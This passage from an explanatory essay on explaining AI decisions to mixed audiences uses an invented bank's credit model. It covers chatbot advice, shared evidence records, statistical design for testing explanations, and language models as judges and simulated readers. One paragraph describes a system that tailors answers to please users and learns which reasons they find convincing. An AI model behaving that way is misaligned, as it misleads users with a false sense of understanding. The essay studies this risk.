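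When people first judged an application correctly and the AI then disagreed, those who got only its advice kept their correct answer 57% of the time on average. People with the dashboard did so 29% of the time, and people with the GPT-4 chatbot 11%. The AI was wrong on only three of the ten applications, so each person contributed few such cases, but the difference between the dashboard and the chatbot was still significant. The chatbot group also took 62 minutes on average, compared with 34 for the dashboard group, and was no more accurate.

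He and colleagues suspect that fluent, plausible answers gave people an illusion of understanding. If so, a system that adapts its answers to please each user could make the illusion worse, since it would learn which reasons that user finds convincing. Rewarding the system for users' correct inferences instead of their satisfaction would remove some of the incentive to please them. Teneggi and colleagues' objective is a step in that direction, though its listener is a neural network rather than a person.

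The evidence that tailoring or conversation improves tested understanding therefore consists of a few modest results. Besides Zhang and colleagues' trial, people scored slightly higher on tests about medical summaries when they had chatted first, and people who used the Explanation Navigator learned to recognise what a chart couldn't show. In all three cases, the people who chatted also received information that the comparison group didn't. When Kruschel and colleagues gave both groups much the same help, the advantage was too small to detect. The benefit may come from the answers rather than the exchange. If so, a bank could get much of it by collecting the questions applicants ask most and printing good answers to them, though a chatbot would still have an advantage with questions nobody had predicted.

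### When everyone has a different account

Another advantage of a printed page is that two people can disagree about it. If each applicant has a private conversation, there is no common text for a court to examine or for applicants to compare. Kim and colleagues reply to this objection that the user can ask the model for a written report at the end, like the minutes of a meeting. The user can then check the report against what they thought they had learned and revise it with the model.

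Minutes of a conversation would help with that conversation, but they wouldn't make it consistent with any other. Two applicants with the same score could leave with reports that stress different things, though each report might be accurate about what it covers. The model would also write the minutes itself, including for conversations in which it gave a misleading answer.

*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) proposes a design that addresses more of the problem. The design keeps one versioned body of evidence, including assumptions, test results and unresolved disagreements, and links a separate explanation for each audience to it. Each explanation must identify its simplifications and direct readers to the supporting material or to someone who can explain it. When the evidence changes, the people responsible review every explanation that depends on it.

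At the invented bank, the applicant's letter, the loan officer's notes and the regulator's file would all refer to the same stored score and model version. If the bank changed the deduction for postcodes, it would have to check all three documents. The minutes of a chatbot conversation could also refer to that record, so an applicant's adviser could find statements that contradict it. This design is similar to the hospitable record, but it organises answers by audience rather than by question.

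Zhu and colleagues tried the design only on hypothetical cases, not on people. They note that somebody has to maintain the links, and that a shared account can come to be treated as the official interpretation, so a critic may need an independent one. They warn more generally that personalisation can turn into persuasion or surveillance. Shared evidence offers limited protection against persuasion, because the bank can still choose which parts of it to present, as it could in the true but misleading letter about the postcode.

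Privacy also limits the design. The applicant who asks why the neighbour got the loan can't follow the link to the neighbour's payment history. Zhu and colleagues propose that an explanation should disclose what its readers can't inspect, so the letter would have to state that the comparison rests on data the applicant can't see.

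## How should an explanation be tested on a mixed audience?

A bank that writes one letter for applicants and another for its staff still has to find out whether each group understands its letter. Most tests of explanations produce a single average, and with a mixed audience that average can depend more on who took part than on the explanation.

Suppose an explanation of the bank's credit model raises experts' accuracy on a test by 15 percentage points and lowers novices' accuracy by 5. A researcher who recruits equal numbers of each finds an average gain of 5 points and recommends the explanation. Another researcher recruits nine novices for every expert and finds an average loss of 3 points. Both calculations are correct. With three novices for every expert, the average effect would be zero, and the explanation would seem neither to help nor to harm anyone.

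### Setting up the test

The bank could detect both effects with this design:

1. Decide what each group must be able to do afterwards, and write questions that test it. Applicants might have to say which change would have got them the loan, and loan officers might have to spot wrong scores. Give both groups a shared core of questions, because a gap between groups means little if they took different tests.
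2. Before anyone sees the explanation, test how much people know about lending and, separately, how well they read such charts. Fix the boundary between novices and experts before looking at any results.
3. Recruit equal numbers of novices and experts, even if most real recipients are novices.
4. Within each group, randomly assign half the people to the explanation and half to whatever they would otherwise get, such as the bare score.
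5. Ask everyone the same core questions, and ask separately how well they think they understood.
6. In each group, subtract the average score without the explanation from the average score with it. Then compare the two results.

If the bank learns only that experts score 80% with the explanation and novices 55%, it can't tell whether the explanation helped either group, because experts might outscore novices with any explanation, or with none. It also needs the comparison in step 4. If experts score 65% and novices 60% without the explanation, the bank can tell that the explanation helped experts and hurt novices.

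The questions must also be hard enough for experts, because those who already get 95% right can gain at most 5 points. Novices may then seem to benefit more even if the explanation suits experts better. To find out whether separate letters are worth writing, the bank has to try both letters on both groups, since everyone might do best with the same one.

### How many people it takes

Gaps between groups are usually harder to detect than average effects. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, works out how much harder. Suppose N people take part, half of them in each group, and half of each group see the explanation. Individual scores have a standard deviation of σ. The average effect compares two sets of N/2 people, so its standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is

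√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The difference between the two group effects combines four sets of N/4 people:

√(4 · σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The chance error in estimating a difference in effect between groups is twice that for the average effect, and halving it takes four times as many people. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes four times the sample needed to detect the average effect itself, and detecting a difference half that size takes sixteen times. Gelman treats the smaller difference as a reasonable default in fields such as psychology and medicine.

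The table applies these formulas to a test with σ = 20 points, an average effect of 5 points and an 80% chance of detecting each effect.

| Effect on experts | Effect on novices | Difference | People needed to detect the average | People needed to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25 | 3.75 | 2.5 | 500 | 8,000 |
| 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 500 | 500 |
| 15 | −5 | 20 | 500 | 125 |

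The bank's invented explanation is in the last row. When an explanation helps one group and harms another, the difference between the effects on the two groups can be easier to detect than the average effect. A study large enough to detect a 5-point average effect should therefore also detect a reversal this large, provided it includes enough people from both groups. If only 10% of participants were experts, the study would need about 2.8 times as many people to detect the same difference as it would with equal groups. It is better to recruit equal numbers from each group and then weight the results to match the real audience.

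Detecting a moderate difference between groups still takes many people. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting a difference half as large. When such a study does find a significant result, it overestimates the difference more than threefold on average. Adjusting for pre-test scores roughly halves the number of people required if those scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the final scores.

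Data Colada, a blog about research methods, warns against concluding that two groups differ because one effect is significant and the other isn't. Suppose experts gain 8 points and novices gain 4, each with a standard error of 4. Only the experts' gain is significant, but the difference between the groups is 4 points with a standard error of 5.7, which could easily be chance. Data Colada also suspects that many published group differences come from researchers who kept dividing their participants in different ways until they found a significant result.

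### What to report

If the bank has to send everyone the same letter, an average weighted to match its real applicants is useful. But nobody can work out from an average how each group did, or recalculate it for another bank's customers.

Reporting the score of the worst-off group would draw attention to the novices, but would hide how many of them there are and how everyone else did. The lowest measured score also tends to be below that group's true score. If five groups all have a true score of 60%, each measured with a standard error of 5 points, the lowest result will be about 54% on average. A developer might then rewrite the explanation for a group that scored lower only by chance.

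The share of people who pass a threshold can show what an average hides. In Baer and colleagues' heatmap experiment, for example, few people scored close to the average. But if the pass mark is 80%, an explanation that raises a novice's score from 20% to 75% gets no credit. Researchers have to justify the pass mark and report how many people pass without the explanation.

Reporting results separately for each purpose can show that applicants learned how to improve their score but not how to contest the decision. It doesn't show whether the same people can do both, and it splits the data into small portions. Two groups and six purposes make twelve comparisons. If these were independent and each was tested at the 5% level, there would be a 46% chance of at least one significant result even if the explanation had no effect.

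Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, propose a "nutrition label" that states an explanation's purpose and rates its interpretability, accuracy, elaborateness (depth of detail) and faithfulness. They want developers to look beyond whether people accept an explanation, citing a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer in which people were satisfied with empty reasons that had only the form of an explanation. But the label doesn't record what each group could do after reading the explanation. The accompanying table also suggests that low faithfulness is enough for people affected by a decision, because their explanations are meant to give them confidence, though an applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs a more faithful explanation.

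A more useful report would have a row for each group and purpose, showing the number of people tested, their scores with and without the explanation, the margin of error and the share who passed. The average could go underneath, with the mix of recipients it is based on.

### Language models as judges

Large tests are expensive, so researchers have tried using language models to rate explanations. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings from 14 models with ratings from 216 people. One of the models had also written the texts being rated, which were 18 types of explanation for why a system had recommended a film. The people rated 100 examples of five types. The ratings covered qualities such as satisfaction and perceived understanding, but the study did not test actual understanding.

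The model closest to the human ratings, a version of Grok, had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.446 with them, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Researchers conventionally want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. The model's ranking of the explanations had a correlation of 0.409 with people's ranking (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order).

People agreed with one another much less, with alphas between 0.04 and 0.11 for the five types. The model probably did better because the researchers compared it with people's average ratings, which are steadier than individual ratings. If so, it was good at predicting an average that hides differences between readers. The models' ratings also varied less from one another than people's did.

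Only one of the five types of explanation had a writer that knew how the system had reached its recommendation, and both people and models rated that type lowest. People's favourite type came from a writer that knew nothing about the viewer's tastes or the system and had to invent reasons. A model that also rates plausible inventions highly may predict people's ratings well, but it won't protect them from being misled. Wardatzky and colleagues recommend checking the facts separately and using models to choose which explanations to test on people.

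One study left explanations written for knowledgeable users out of its human test, so its results don't show whether a model can judge which explanations suit experts and which suit novices. Validation studies often have similar gaps. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) used a human benchmark of 38 people, mostly researchers and students.

Comparisons between models and people can also mislead because of how researchers score the answers. Hong and Roth found that self-explanations helped language models predict GPT-4's answers far more than they helped people. But the models could decline to guess, and declining counted as an error, while people had to choose yes or no. In one condition, explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy from 36% to 66%, largely because it attempted 77% of the questions instead of 44%. On the questions it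 attempted, its accuracy rose only from 81% to 85%.

### Language models as novices and experts

A model asked to play different kinds of reader may not be a good substitute for a mixed audience. In *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation*, Panda (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 take a 53-question test of chart reading as a person with low, medium or high skill. When it saw the charts as images, it got 75%, 73% and 75% right, respectively. The simulated low-skilled reader did as well as the high-skilled one, even though its instructions described someone who struggles with most charts. The questions on which the simulated readers differed also weren't the ones that separate skilled from unskilled people.

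Panda suggests using such readers to compare early designs, but not to make final evaluations. Even the early use is doubtful if the aim is to find a design that suits unskilled readers, since this model didn't reproduce their difficulties.

Balog and Bakken (2026) found the same problem with reading in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*. Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 answered 69% of questions about short texts correctly. Six language models told to answer like a typical fifth-grader got between 95.6% and 98.5% right, and more capable models tended to be less realistic.

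Balog and Bakken then limited the models' memory. A model could note down at most four facts from a text and had to answer without seeing the text again. This brought Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite within about 3 points of the pupils' average, but its success on individual questions still didn't closely match theirs. The correlation was 0.30, compared with 0.90 between two halves of the pupils. Random guessing had a higher correlation with the pupils' results, at 0.41, probably because questions with several correct boxes to tick are hard for both guessers and pupils. A simulated reader can therefore match a group's average score without showing which parts of a text the group will misunderstand.

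*Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* by Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) tested 11 models on 489 American school-test questions. No combination of model and prompt consistently matched the average pupil across subjects and grades.

Simulations can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A researcher who relied on them could mistake a flaw in the simulation for a difference between groups, or miss a real difference.

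Some results are more encouraging. *MirrorBench* (2026) describes an earlier study, SimulatorArena, in which simulated users with detailed profiles ranked AI assistants for maths tutoring and document writing much as people did. *ConSim* (2025) uses language models as readers of explanations and presents this as a way to run large preliminary experiments, not as a replacement for human studies.

The bank could use simulated readers to help find ambiguous test questions or discard broken explanations. Before using them to compare groups, it should check whether they reproduce a gap it has already measured in people. That check requires at least one human test, so simulation can save money only on later versions of the explanation.

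### When the reader's questions change the explanation

A chatbot's answers depend on what people ask, so the bank can't test a fixed text. It has to assign people at random to the chatbot or a printed page, then ask everyone questions that the researchers wrote before any conversation began.

If novices learn less from the chatbot than experts do, the chatbot may have explained things badly, or the novices may not have known what to ask. To investigate, the bank could pair each person who uses the chatbot with someone from the same group who only reads the transcript. If the readers do as well, printed answers would be enough. If the chatbot users do better, they may have benefited from taking part or from getting answers to their own questions. Comparing people who asked many questions with people who asked few wouldn't settle why novices learned less, because keener people probably ask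 more.

Another group of novices could read the experts' transcripts. If they learned more than novices who read other novices' transcripts, the novices' questions would be part of the problem, and the chatbot should suggest better ones.

Simulated readers are especially risky when they talk to the explainer, because their replies affect the explanation under test. *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (2025) describes a framework in which simulated users have such conversations and a language model judges the result, partly on whether the tone suits the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong.

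*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) checks simulated students against 2,000 real tutoring conversations, comparing their mistakes, their language and how tutors respond to them. A bank could do the same with conversations between its chatbot and real applicants. Without this check, a simulated novice might describe the problem better than a real one would, and so get a clearer explanation. It might also score higher on the test because it already knew the answers.
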